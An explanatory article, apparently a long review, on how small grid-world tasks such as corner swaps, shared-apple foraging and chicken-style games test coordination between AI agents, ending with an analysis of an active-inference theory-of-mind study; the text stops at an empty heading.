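# Small grid-world tests of coordination between AI agents, and what they show about cooperation

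## What these tasks are and why researchers use them

A grid world is a simulated board of cells on which artificial agents move one step at a time under fixed rules. Researchers have used grid worlds since the early 1990s to study what agents do when each agent's success depends on the others' moves. Many of the boards are tiny, with two agents on nine or twenty-five cells, and the tasks are simple to state, such as passing without colliding, catching something together, or dividing food that only one agent can eat. People often use the results to draw much broader conclusions about what makes artificial agents cooperate.

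In a simple example, one agent starts in the top-left corner of a 3×3 grid and another in the bottom-right, and each has to reach the other's starting corner. A person understands this task immediately, but a program needs much more detail, and each choice the designer makes in supplying it changes what the agents have to do.

In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) gave their agents nine actions on this board: four straight steps, four diagonal steps and standing still. With diagonal steps, the shortest route for each agent takes two steps and runs through the centre, so at least one of them must take an extra step to go round. Without diagonal steps, the shortest route takes four steps, and one agent can follow the top and right edges while the other follows the bottom and left, so neither needs an extra step.

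The agents usually move at the same time, so each chooses its step before seeing the other's. The designer also decides what the agents can see. In this swap each agent sees both positions, while in some larger grids an agent sees only the few cells around it.

A grid world needs rules for what counts as a collision and what happens after one. Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, collected the definitions used by researchers who plan routes for many robots at once. Nearly all of them forbid two agents from occupying the same cell at the same time. Most search-based planners also forbid two neighbours from trading places in a single step, but let an agent enter a cell that another is just leaving. The ban on trading places is what makes a one-lane corridor difficult, since without it the agents would pass through each other. The consequences of a collision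 vary too. In Pitliya and colleagues' task, agents that collide stay stuck for good, so one mistake can ruin the whole episode. In the grid games of *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (2012), when two agents try to enter the same cell, a coin flip decides which one does, and the other stays put and may lose only a single step.

The designer must also choose how to reward the agents and when to end the game. Agents race each other if the game ends at the first arrival, but depend on each other if it ends only when both stand on their targets. Stern and colleagues list two common ways to score the result, the time until the last agent arrives and the sum of all the agents' times. On the 3×3 board with diagonals, if one agent crosses the centre in two steps and the other goes round in three, the last arrival comes at step 3 and the sum is 5. If both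 go round, the last arrival still comes at step 3 but the sum is 6, so only the sum reflects the unnecessary detour.

### The Markov game

Together, these choices define a Markov game, also called a stochastic game, which is a model of several agents acting in one changing environment. At each step, every agent picks an action. The current state and the combined actions then determine, possibly with some randomness, the next state and a reward for each agent. In the corner swap, a state is a pair of positions, and there are 72 states with the agents in different cells. The collision rule helps determine the next state.

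Zehfroosh and Tanner (2020), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for General-Sum Markov Games*, write the two-player version as

M = (S, A¹, A², R¹, R², T, γ)

Here S is the set of states and Aⁱ the set of actions open to agent i. Rⁱ(s, a¹, a²) is agent i's reward when the agents take actions a¹ and a² in state s, and T(s, a¹, a², s′) is the probability that state s′ follows. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy πⁱ gives the probability of each of agent i's actions in each state. The value of a state to agent i is its expected return, the discounted total of its rewards from there on:

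vⁱ(s, π¹, π²) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Rⁱ(sₜ, a¹ₜ, a²ₜ) | s₀ = s ], with t = 0, 1, 2, …

If the reward for arriving is 1 and γ is 0.9, a two-step crossing is worth 0.9 and a three-step detour 0.81. Both policies appear in the formula, so agent 1 cannot work out how good its own policy is without some assumption about π². A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither agent can gain by changing its own policy alone.

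The rewards determine the type of game. If R¹ and R² are identical, the agents form a team; if the rewards always sum to zero, one agent's gain is the other's loss. The corner swap falls between the two and is called general-sum, because each agent has its own goal and both can reach theirs. If agents observe only part of the state, the model also needs a rule for what each agent observes, and a policy may then depend on everything the agent has observed so far.

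### The main families of task

In the swap task, agents must pass each other. In a common variant, a wall with one gap divides the board, and only one agent can use the gap at a time. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) has a 3×3 version in which the centre cell is the only way through and each agent prefers the other to yield. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) trained two agents whose paths had to cross. One learned to push ahead, and the other learned to go around it.

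In pursuit tasks, hunters chase moving prey. Teamwork is optional when one hunter can make the catch alone, but some capture rules require two hunters to stand on or beside the prey together.

Other tasks have a single item that only one agent can take. In Pitliya and colleagues' foraging task, both agents know of one apple, and if they reach it at the same time, chance decides which of them eats it. They do better by going to different places. A situation in which agents do well only by choosing differently is called anti-coordination.

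Level-based foraging, which Albrecht and Ramamoorthy introduced in 2013, assigns a numerical level to every agent and food item. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) states that a group of agents next to an item can collect it if their levels add up to at least the item's. *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) divides the reward in proportion to the levels of the agents that collected the item. Suppose the board holds one item of level 3 and one of level 1, and agents of levels 1 and 2 collect the larger item together. That item carries 0.75 of the total reward, so the level-2 agent receives 0.5 and the level-1 agent 0.25. Either agent can then collect the small item alone for the remaining 0.25, so agents that had to cooperate for the first item compete for the second. *LLM-Guided Communication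 for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes this competition by setting the food levels so high that no agent can collect an item alone.

Finally, in harvesting tasks, agents draw on a stock that regrows more slowly the less of it is left. Each agent gains by taking more now, but if all do so, the stock collapses and all lose, which makes the task a social dilemma. Regrowth alone does not create this dilemma. In the task used by Pitliya and colleagues, apples also regrow, but they do so with a 25% chance per step in the cells where they can grow, regardless of how many remain, so agents cannot overharvest.

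Much of this work goes back to a few early papers, including Tan's *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (1993), which compared hunters that learned independently with "cooperative" hunters that shared observations, experience or learned policies. When a catch required two hunters, those that could sense their partner or exchange observations started slowly but ended up performing better than the independent learners ever did.

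*Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) introduced the formal model to the field, using a game of soccer on a 4×5 grid. The program carried out the two players' moves in random order, and a player who ran into a stationary opponent lost the ball. The game was zero-sum, and Littman acknowledged that this restriction excluded cooperation.

Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, dropped the restriction. Their learner estimated values for joint actions and assumed that both players would act according to an equilibrium of those estimates. Learning always converged in a two-player grid game with one set of equilibrium values, but sometimes failed to converge in another game with three. Pairs that used the method were also more likely to find a jointly optimal path than pairs of ordinary single-agent learners. Later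 work repeats this comparison between agents that take account of a partner and agents that do not. Littman remained doubtful about general-sum games, writing in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* that it is not clear they "can be meaningfully solved".

### Coordination, cooperation and altruism

Researchers use these words loosely, and Tan's "cooperative" hunters are a fair example. Three boards help to keep them apart.

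Coordination means choosing actions that fit together, whatever the agents' motives. *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare* (2022) places two agents at opposite corners of a 4×4 grid and has each visit one of the two remaining corners without a collision. The agents need to pick different corners, but neither has to give anything up or care how the other fares.

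Cooperation means acting in a way that benefits others or the group and, in the stricter sense, doing so at some loss or risk to oneself. Some of the foraging tasks in *Learning Task Embeddings for Teamwork Adaptation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) subtract 0.1 from an agent's reward for every failed attempt to pick up food. An agent therefore takes a risk when it tries to lift an item too heavy for it alone, because it loses reward if its partner stays away. If the partner helps, both gain.

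In tests of altruism, one agent helps another without sharing in the gain. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) built a grid with a door that stays open only while a helper stands on a switch. Behind the door is an apple that only the other agent, the leader, can collect. The helper receives no reward from the environment and instead learns to maximise the leader's choice, which in the simplest version is the number of states the leader can reach within a fixed number of steps. Standing on the switch lets the leader reach more of the grid, so the helper learns to stand there without any information about the leader's goal.

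This helper is "socially aware" in the sense that it predicts its partner's behaviour. The phrase can also mean that an agent gives weight to its partner's outcome. In the notation of the Markov game, prediction gives agent 1 an estimate of π², while caring changes what agent 1 maximises, for example from v¹ to v¹ + w·v² with some positive weight w. An agent can do either without the other. The better-informed agent of Pitliya and colleagues forecasts its partner's next moves, but its preferences concern only its own success. Its detour round the centre helps its partner, but self-interest and a good forecast are enough to explain it, because a collision would have stranded both agents. The same forecast could also help an agent reach an apple before its partner does.

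A non-social agent does neither and treats its partner as part of the surroundings. Watching two agents succeed is not enough to tell which kind they are, because non-social agents can also work well together. *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* reports hunts that looked elaborately coordinated but came from a relatively simple mapping of states to actions.

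It also matters whom an agent succeeds with. In self-play, researchers test an agent with a copy of itself or with the partner it trained with. In cross-play, they test it with a partner that was made or trained separately. In the 3×3 swap without diagonals, two agents that always travel clockwise round the edge never collide, and neither do two that always travel anticlockwise. But if one of each is paired, they meet in a corner after two steps. Always travelling clockwise is a convention, an arbitrary shared rule that settles which of several equally good joint plans the agents use. A perfect score in self-play may reflect only such a convention. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), which concerns language models that must coordinate with partners they have not met, leaves one matrix game out of its main experiments because success there depends largely on both players choosing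 the same arbitrary convention.

Littman's soccer results were an early sign of the same problem. One of his policies, trained with an ordinary learning method against another learner of the same design, won 99.5% of its games against a random opponent and 76.3% against a hand-written one, but none against an opponent trained specifically to beat it. The terms also need careful reading. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif and Atif, 2026), for example, uses "cross-play" for games between teams with different learning methods, and "partner swap" for the test with a separately trained partner.

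### The case for small grids

A computer can search a small board completely with little computation. The corner swap has 72 positions with 81 joint actions in each, which gives 5,832 combinations to examine. The number of states grows quickly with board size. In Atif and Atif's hunting task, with two hunters and two prey, a 5×5 board has about 280,000 states and an 8×8 board has about 11.3 million. After 200,000 training episodes, the agents had visited nearly every state of the smaller board many times, but only about half the states of the larger one, most of them once or twice.

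Completeness also often lets a designer compute the exact best reply to a given partner, and sometimes the equilibria, instead of guessing from what trained agents happen to do. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) describes software that did this kind of analysis for two agents starting at opposite corners of boards from 3×3 to 10×10, although the time for the equilibrium check rose steeply with board size. Exact answers are harder to compute when observation is partial or noisy, even on a small board, because an agent's best action may then depend on everything it has observed so far, and the number of possible histories multiplies with every step.

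For studying cooperation, the main advantage of these tasks is that researchers can isolate a cause more neatly than they could in a warehouse or on a road. *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed MARL* (2026) uses two versions of a task in which two agents must cross a wall through a single gap. In one version the agents can share a cell, while in the other they block each other and cannot cross together. Everything else stays the same, so any difference in the results is probably due to the need to take turns.

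But this control depends on careful design. Atif and Atif compared learning methods that store every value in a table, a set-up researchers choose because it lets them trace a difference in performance to the method. On the 8×8 board, the programming default for choosing between equally valued actions determined which method won, even though the agents had passed a check that they had learned.

Suppose an agent that predicts what its partner will do crosses a 3×3 board, while an agent that makes no prediction gets stuck. This result covers only one board, one collision rule and one partner. To conclude that prediction makes agents cooperate, researchers would need to show that the prediction itself caused the difference, and that the task requires cooperation in a stronger sense than staying out of the way. They would also need to show that the advantage lasts with unfamiliar partners, on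 larger boards, and when an agent has to give something up to help.

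## The game that the rules of a grid create

Once a designer has set the rules and rewards of a small grid, anyone can work out on paper which choices lead to higher rewards, before running any agents. Without this step, an agent's success is hard to interpret, because a simple fixed strategy might have done just as well.

### The corner swap

In the corner swap with diagonal steps, an agent can go straight through the centre in two steps or around it in three. Suppose each agent scores 10 points minus one for every step it takes. If the agents collide, both score 0, because in the task of Pitliya and colleagues they stay stuck permanently. Suppose also that agents going around the centre keep to their right, so they pass on opposite sides of the board. The first number in each cell is the agent's own score and the second is its partner's.

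| | Partner goes straight | Partner goes round |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent goes straight** | 0, 0 | 8, 7 |
| **Agent goes round** | 7, 8 | 7, 7 |

Going round is worth 7 whatever the partner does. Going straight is worth 8 if the partner goes round and 0 if the partner also goes straight. Each agent therefore does best by doing the opposite of its partner, and the game has two equilibria in which neither agent randomises. In each, one agent goes straight and the other goes round. Each agent would rather be the one that goes straight, but the difference is only one point.

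There is also an equilibrium in which both agents randomise. If the partner goes straight with probability p, an agent that goes straight expects 8(1 − p) points and an agent that goes round gets 7 for certain. An agent is willing to randomise only if the two are equal:

8(1 − p) = 7, so p = 1/8

Two agents that play this way crash once in 64 episodes and average 7 points each, the same as if they always went round. A larger penalty for crashing would make them go round more often. If a crash took 100 points from each agent, p would fall to 1/108.

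The bottom-right cell of the table matters most for interpreting experiments. Two agents that always go round score 14 points between them, out of a possible 15, without predicting, caring about or even noticing each other. Always going round is an easy and safe habit, but it is not an equilibrium, because either agent could gain a point by cutting through the centre.

Pitliya and colleagues write that the task required proactive cooperation because reactive strategies would end in deadlock. An agent that reacts only after a crash acts too late, but an agent that always keeps right neither reacts nor predicts. Their baseline is a pair of agents that both head for the centre. On the scoring used here, the pair with one predicting agent beats that baseline 15 points to 0, but would beat a cautious pair by only one point.

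### How single rules change the swap

The 14 points depend on the assumption that both agents keep right. Suppose instead that both use the top and right edges. On their second step they trade places, one going from the top-middle cell to the right-middle cell and the other going the opposite way. This is harmless under the rule that Pitliya and colleagues describe, which covers only agents that try to occupy the same cell. *Where Paths Collide* (2025), a survey of multi-agent route planning, defines it as a collision. If trading places strands the agents and each picks a side at random, two cautious agents crash half the time. They then average 7 points between them instead of 14, so they need a convention about which side to use.

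Another rule determines whether an agent can enter a cell just as another agent leaves it. If this is allowed, an agent can step sideways out of its corner to let its partner through, enter the centre as its partner leaves, and arrive on the third step. Some planners forbid such "following" moves. Stern and colleagues point out that this ban also rules out trading places and rings of agents in which each moves into the next one's cell.

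Changing what happens in a collision can produce a different game. The table below uses the same illustrative scores and assumes that agents going round keep right.

| Rule | Both straight | One straight, one round | Both round | Best choice for a self-interested agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A collision strands both | 0, 0 | 8, 7 | 7, 7 | The opposite of its partner's |
| Agents may share a cell | 8, 8 | 8, 7 | 7, 7 | Straight |
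| A coin flip decides who enters; trading places allowed | 7.5, 7.5 on average | 8, 7 | 7, 7 | Straight |
| A coin flip decides who enters; trading places forbidden | 7, 7 on average | 8, 7 | 7, 7 | Straight, which is never worse |
| A collision strands both; each scores by the last arrival | 0, 0 | 7, 7 | 7, 7 | Round, which is never worse |

The averages in the coin-flip rows come from following the loser's route. The loser waits one step in its corner while the winner takes the centre. If the agents may trade places, the loser then crosses and arrives on step 3. If they may not, it has to step aside first and arrives on step 4. Either way, a collision causes so little delay that heading for the centre is always a sound choice. An agent that gives way on such a board may be polite, or it may have learned the task badly.

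The last row also removes the conflict, but does so with a shared reward. *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sintes, Bušić and Zhu, 2026) uses a similar reward in its task with a wall and one gap. The team loses a point per step until both agents stand on their targets, when it receives 10. If the corner swap used such a reward, an agent would lose nothing by going round, since neither benefits from arriving first. Two agents that always keep right would then get the best possible score.

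### One apple, two agents

In the foraging task, one agent leaves a known apple to the other. This looks like a clearer test of generosity, but whether the agent loses anything by doing it depends on a few numbers.

Take a short episode in which each agent can eat at most one apple and counts only its own. Both know of an apple in the bottom-right corner. If both go for it, each gets it half the time. The alternative is to look in another cell. Suppose that cell starts empty and gains an apple with a chance of 25% per step, and that an apple stays there until someone eats it. The probability of finding one after n steps is

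q = 1 − 0.75ⁿ

which is 0.44 after two steps and 0.58 after three.

| | Partner goes for the known apple | Partner looks elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent goes for the known apple** | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, q |
| **Agent looks elsewhere** | q, 1 | q, q |

The bottom-right cell assumes that the two agents search different cells.

With only two steps available, an agent does better by going for the known apple whatever its partner does. If both go for it, each expects 0.5 apples. If one looks elsewhere instead, its expected catch falls to 0.44 and its partner's rises to 1, so looking elsewhere is cooperation in the strict sense. Two agents that meet often could take turns doing this and each average 0.72 apples per episode.

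With three steps, the same move raises the agent's own expected catch from 0.5 to 0.58. Its partner still gains, but a selfish agent that expects its partner to go for the known apple would make the same choice. The game now has the same form as the swap. It has two equilibria in which the agents do different things, and a third in which each goes for the known apple with probability 2(1 − q), or about 0.84.

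Other settings have the same effect. With two steps, increasing the chance of a new apple from 25% to 30% per step raises q to 0.51, enough to make searching the selfish choice. The agents' initial beliefs also matter. In the task of Pitliya and colleagues, they do not know whether the other orchard cells already hold apples. An agent that believes a cell is 50% likely to hold an apple expects a 0.72 chance of finding one there after two steps, and any initial probability above one in nine makes the search worthwhile.

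The rule for ties is just as important. The paper's main text places both agents at the same distance from the known apple, but according to its appendix, the predicting agent looks elsewhere because its partner will get there first. In that case the slower agent has no chance at the known apple and loses nothing by leaving it. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a harsher tie rule in its own test environment, where two agents that pick the same contested target both get nothing. Under that rule too, looking elsewhere would be the selfish choice when the partner is heading for the known apple, even with q at 0.44. In all these cases, an onlooker would see an agent walk away from an apple and would have to calculate its expected rewards to tell generosity from self-interest.

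### Writing chicken into a grid

In the corner swap, an agent that goes round gets 7 whether its partner also goes round or pushes ahead. Zhang and Mazumdar (2026), in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, built a board on which an agent that goes round gets less if its partner pushes ahead.

Two agents start in the top-left corner of a 5×5 grid. The bottom-right corner is a cooperation zone for both. The top-right corner is a defection zone for one agent, and the bottom-left corner is a defection zone for the other. At every step, each agent receives a reward that depends on where both stand. Ordinary cells give no reward, and an agent waiting in the cooperation zone gets 1 while its partner is still on an ordinary cell. Once both have settled in one of these zones, the rewards per step are as follows.

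| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0.5, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

An agent does best by defecting against a cooperator, second best when both cooperate, third best when it cooperates alone, and worst when both defect. Game theorists call a game with this ordering chicken, after the dare in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A designer could turn it into a prisoner's dilemma by changing only the reward for mutual defection, from 0 to 1, because an agent would then do better to defect even against a defector.

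As Zhang and Mazumdar note, the game has two equilibria in which one agent defects and the other cooperates. In a third, both randomise. If the partner cooperates with probability c, defecting earns 3c and cooperating earns 2c + 0.5(1 − c), so the two are equal when c is 1/3. Each agent then averages 1 point per step, half of what it would get from mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation gives the highest total, 4 points per step, but it is not an equilibrium of the table.

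Guarding against the worst case works even better here than in the swap. An agent that cooperates gets at least 0.5, while one that defects may get nothing, so two cautious agents both cooperate and reach the best total. Zhang and Mazumdar use this reasoning to explain why agents trained to be wary of their partners settled into stable behaviour more consistently than agents that only maximised expected reward. The wary agents cooperate to avoid the risk of getting nothing, and they need not value their partner's reward to do so.

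The grid adds time, which the table leaves out. An agent's own defection corner is four steps from the start, and the cooperation corner is eight. An agent that enters its defection zone has to stay there until the episode ends, and its partner can see this. An agent that hurries to its own corner can therefore commit itself before its partner reaches the cooperation corner, much like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. The partner's best reply is then to accept 0.5 per step.

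The cooperation zone restricts movement less strongly. An agent there is forced to stay with probability 0.7 at each step, so it can eventually leave if it keeps trying. Walking to its defection corner takes it through three unrewarded steps, which lose it 6 points compared with staying. It then earns one extra point per step for as long as its partner remains in the cooperation zone. Episodes last 50 steps, so an agent that leaves early has time to more than recover the 6 points. Mutual cooperation on this board can therefore break down at any point until too few steps remain to do so.

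### Why identical agents struggle to split up

In both the swap and the apple task, the two agents must do different things to get the best total. Identical agents have trouble with this, and Yuan and colleagues prove a limit on how well such agents can do.

Suppose two agents choose among K targets at the same time, each drawing independently from the same probabilities p₁, …, p_K. They pick the same target with probability p₁² + … + p_K². Since the probabilities add up to 1, this sum is smallest when they are all equal, and it is then 1/K. It follows that

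P(different targets) = 1 − (p₁² + … + p_K²) ≤ 1 − 1/K

With two targets, two identical agents choose different ones at most half the time. With eight, the limit is 7/8 for a single choice. To clear all eight in the minimum of four steps, the agents have to choose different targets at every step, with two fewer targets each time. The limit for doing so is 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 0.27. More intelligent agents can't exceed these limits, which depend only on the number of agents and targets. Meeting at the same target is much easier, since identical agents can do it every time by always choosing the same one.

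The same reasoning limits the expected score in the corner swap. If both agents go straight with the same probability p, their expected total is 14 + 2p − 16p² points, which reaches its maximum of 14.06 at p = 1/16. Two agents that always go round score 14, almost as much as any pair can expect when both choose independently and with the same probability. To gain the remaining point, the agents need some difference between them that determines which one gives way.

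Often the board supplies one. The agents start in different corners, and a rule such as "the agent from the top-left goes straight" uses this to reach 15 points every time. The limit applies only as long as both agents draw from the same probabilities. Yuan and colleagues also prove a more general version, in which δ measures how far the two agents' probabilities differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if the agents never choose the same target:

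P(different targets) ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)²/K

Success is certain only if δ = 1. One bit of information, such as which agent is the leader and which the follower, can be enough if both agents draw the same conclusion from it. Predicting the partner does not supply that bit. If both agents predict in the same way from the same information, their predictions match, and so do the replies they choose.

How much this matters depends again on the collision rule. If two identical agents choose between two gaps at random and lose only a step when they pick the same one, they have a 31 in 32 chance of choosing different gaps within five attempts. If the first collision strands them, they get only one attempt, with a 1 in 2 chance of success.

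### Traffic rules fixed in advance

People on a pavement or a road rarely need to predict each other in detail, because they share rules about which side to use and who goes first. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) studies the same solution for programs and mobile robots. It defines a social law as a restriction on agents' actions that a designer chooses in advance so that agents can pursue their own goals without getting in each other's way.

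In *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026), two agents start at opposite corners of a 2×2 board and must swap places without moving diagonally. As on the 3×3 board without diagonals, they collide in a corner if one travels clockwise and the other anticlockwise. Without a law, neither agent can guarantee that it will arrive, but both always do if a law allows only clockwise movement.

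To measure how well a law works on larger boards, Fernandez and colleagues first compute E, the reward each agent could earn if it planned as though its partner did nothing. They then compute F, the reward the agent earns when all agents follow such plans at once. An agent may have several equally good plans, so they use the combination that gives that agent the lowest reward. For positive rewards, the environment's robustness, α, is the lowest ratio F/E among the agents. If α is 1, every agent can plan as if it were alone and lose nothing. A partner that does nothing would be an obstacle if it stood on the agent's target, so in the experiments the agents begin outside the grid and drop into it.

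The tests used boards two cells high and n cells long, where each step deducted 1 point and a collision deducted 100 and ended the episode. When the agents travelled along separate rows and their moves never failed, robustness (α) was 1 without any law, because each agent had only one best route. When the agents had to switch corners, each had to change rows once and could do so in any column without lengthening its route. This made collisions possible, and robustness was low. A law that made both agents travel clockwise and change rows only at the last possible point brought α back to 1 without lengthening either journey. Once moves could fail at random, no arrangement was perfectly robust.

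A law that makes agents safer can still leave them worse off. In a second version of the task, agents could move fast for a penalty of 1 point per step, at the risk of slipping into the wrong cell, or slowly and safely for a penalty of 2. A law that made everyone move slowly helped when agents travelled in opposite directions along neighbouring rows and fast moves sometimes slipped. In the corner switch with the clockwise law, it helped on short boards, but on long ones the extra penalty for every step outweighed the danger it removed. Without the clockwise law, it only added to the agents' penalties.

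On the 3×3 board with diagonals, a law that everyone must keep right and stay out of the centre guarantees the same combined 14 points that two cautious agents get. A law that gives priority to the agent that starts at the top-left guarantees 15, but one agent always gets 8 and the other 7. If both agents can see the same coin flip and let it decide who has priority, they average 7.5 each.

These laws also differ in whether agents have a reason to obey them. An agent that knows its partner will keep right can gain a point by cutting through the centre, so the keep-right law needs enforcement, or agents that cannot break it. The priority law needs neither, because each agent's prescribed route is its best reply to the other's. Fernandez and colleagues assume that all agents obey. That assumption is reasonable for a fleet of robots with one owner, but much less so for agents built by different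 people.

### When a task requires cooperation

Fernandez and colleagues describe their agents as neither adversarial nor cooperative, and α measures only how much agents interfere with each other. When α is at its maximum of 1, an agent earns as much as it could have beside a partner that did nothing. α would not reflect help from a partner that made new things possible.

In *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning*, Zhang and Kambhampati (2014) define a planning problem as having required cooperation if no single agent could achieve the goal. They prove that deciding whether a problem requires cooperation is intractable in general, so no efficient method is likely to work for every case. They try to identify the conditions that can make cooperation necessary, separately for agents with the same abilities and agents with different ones, and show that a single agent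 can solve any problem in which none of these conditions holds.

The intractability matters little on a tiny board. A designer can remove the partner and compute how well the remaining agent does. In the corner swap with diagonals, an agent alone on the board reaches its corner in two steps and scores 8, which is also the most it could get with a partner. An agent alone in the one-apple task always gets the known apple. In both tasks, a partner can only lower an agent's score, so the agents only have to limit that loss. By contrast, an agent alone gets nothing to eat if the food is too heavy for one agent or is behind the door that stays open only while someone stands on a switch.

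A task can require two agents without requiring either to give anything up. Two agents that lift a heavy item and share the reward both gain, and each may have purely selfish reasons to take part. In the two-step version of the apple task, either agent could manage alone, but the one that looks elsewhere gives something up so that its partner gains. The switch task would require both a second agent and a sacrifice if the helper on the switch had a reward of its own to give up.

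## Planning agents with and without a model of their partner

Pitliya and colleagues at the company VERSES ran both the corner swap and the task with one known apple to test whether an agent does better with a theory of mind, the ability to represent that others have beliefs and goals of their own. Each agent has a model of the board from the start and uses it to plan its moves, rather than learning by trial and error, so its choices depend on what it takes into account when planning.

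### How an active-inference agent chooses

The agents plan by active inference, a theory of perception and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed to explain how brains work. An active-inference agent has a model of how its surroundings produce what it observes and how its actions change those surroundings. It also has preferences, which the designer writes as probabilities, assigning higher ones to observations the agent is meant to want more.

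The agent chooses actions by their expected free energy, G, and lower values are better:

G(a) = E[ −ln P(o | C) − D_KL( Q(s | o) ‖ Q(s) ) ] + E[ G(next action) ]

Here a is the action, o is what the agent will observe after it, C is the agent's preferences, s is the state of the world, and Q is the agent's beliefs. The first term, which Pitliya and colleagues call utility, is small when the agent expects to observe what it prefers. The second, the information gain, measures how far the observation would shift the agent's beliefs. The last adds the expected free energy of the actions that follow.

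To see how the terms combine, suppose an agent's preferences assign a probability of 0.9 to eating an apple and 0.1 to going hungry. For simplicity, the agent eats any apple in the cell it moves to and plans only one step ahead.

| Cell the agent could move to | Expected −ln P(o given C) | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to hold an apple | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 50% likely to hold an apple | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
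| Certain to be empty | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |

The agent then picks each cell with probability proportional to e^(−G), which gives 56% for the certain apple, 38% for the uncertain cell and 6% for the empty one. Stronger preferences would make the choice more decisive. If the agent learns that a partner will take the certain apple first, that cell's G rises to 2.30 and the uncertain cell becomes the best choice. The apple experiment below works similarly.

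Information gain can also lead an agent to take a detour. *Active Inference Demo*, a tutorial for the pymdp software library that Pitliya and colleagues used, puts a simulated rat on a grid with cheese in one place and an electric shock in another. The rat has to visit two cues in sequence before it can tell which place is which, and it does so because the cues reduce its uncertainty.

Pitliya and colleagues use a version of active inference called sophisticated inference. The agent builds a tree of possible futures instead of scoring fixed sequences of moves. For each move, it considers what it might observe, what it would then believe, and which move it would choose next.

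### Separate beliefs and a shared tree

The agent with theory of mind (red in the paper) keeps two separate sets of beliefs. The first covers its own state, such as its position, and the rest of the world. The second, which is the new part, covers the state of its partner (purple) and what purple believes about the world.

This lets red represent a partner whose beliefs are wrong. Suppose red has seen that the apple in a corner is gone, but purple has not. Red can work out what purple will find in that corner from purple's position and red's own beliefs about the world, and what purple expects to find there from the same position and purple's beliefs.

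Red's planning tree grows in five stages for each step it looks ahead.

1. Red lists the moves purple could make and judges how likely each one is, given the beliefs and goals it attributes to purple. It also works out how each move would change purple's beliefs.
2. For each of purple's likely moves, red updates its own beliefs about the world, using the difference between what purple would believe before and after the move. It then evaluates its own possible moves, so the tree has a branch for each pair of moves.
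3. For each pair, red works out what it would probably observe and what it would then believe.
4. Red does the same for purple. It combines purple's position with its own updated beliefs about the world, and revises its picture of what purple would believe.
5. Red passes the values of G back up the tree, weighting each by how likely the observations are. It averages over purple's moves according to their probabilities and so obtains a probability for each of its own moves.

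To look another step ahead, red repeats the process from the first stage at the end of each branch. Without pruning, the tree would soon become very large. Each agent in the swap has nine actions, so one agent planning alone has 729 possible sequences over three steps, and two agents have 531,441 joint sequences. A third agent would raise that to about 387 million. The program reduces this work by dropping branches with improbable moves or observations, but Pitliya and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

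Red uses purple's preferences only in the first stage, to predict what purple will do. It scores its own moves entirely by its own preferences. Red models purple as an agent that plans only for itself and does not model red, so red reasons at theory-of-mind order 1.

### What happened in the two tasks

Each task had two conditions. In the baseline, both agents used sophisticated inference without theory of mind. In the other, the red agent had theory of mind and the purple agent did not. The experiments never paired two agents with theory of mind, so red never had to predict a partner that was also predicting red.

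In the swap, every move worked as intended, and both agents planned three steps ahead. The designers gave the agents a strong preference for reaching their targets and a strong aversion to stepping off the board, but no preference about collisions. Collisions mattered only because they left both agents permanently stuck before they could reach their targets.

Both baseline agents headed for the centre, collided and never reached their targets. When red had theory of mind, it predicted that purple would most likely go through the centre, so it went round, taking one of the four routes in its planning tree that avoided a collision. Both agents then reached their targets.

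In the apple task, agents could only move up, down, left or right, eat, or stay still. They could see each other's positions but check for an apple only in their own cell. Apples could grow only in the top and bottom rows.

Without theory of mind, both agents went to the known apple, and only purple ate. With theory of mind, red predicted that purple would go there, so it searched another cell and found an apple, and both agents ate.

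The main text and the appendix differ on which agent reaches the known apple first. They also differ on planning: the main text gives a horizon of three steps, but the appendix shows a two-step plan for the baseline agent. The appendix is also inconsistent about where red searches, with one passage describing a search to the right and another a search to the left.

Pitliya and colleagues present these results as illustrative runs. They give no averages over random seeds or statistical tests, and list both as future work. This matters less for the swap, because nothing on the board is random and the agents' choices were close to certain. In the apple task, however, red was partly lucky. If the cell it searched had started empty, an apple would have grown there within two steps only 44% of the time.

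The designers also told red what purple's goals were and gave it a fixed model of how purple plans. Red chose its route before purple had moved, so it based its forecast on the goals and starting knowledge the designers had supplied, although the paper's abstract states that the agents infer others' beliefs "solely from observable behaviour". Purple matched red's model, so the runs show that the planning tree works when the model of the partner is right, but not how red would cope with a partner it had to figure out.

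### What the baseline leaves out

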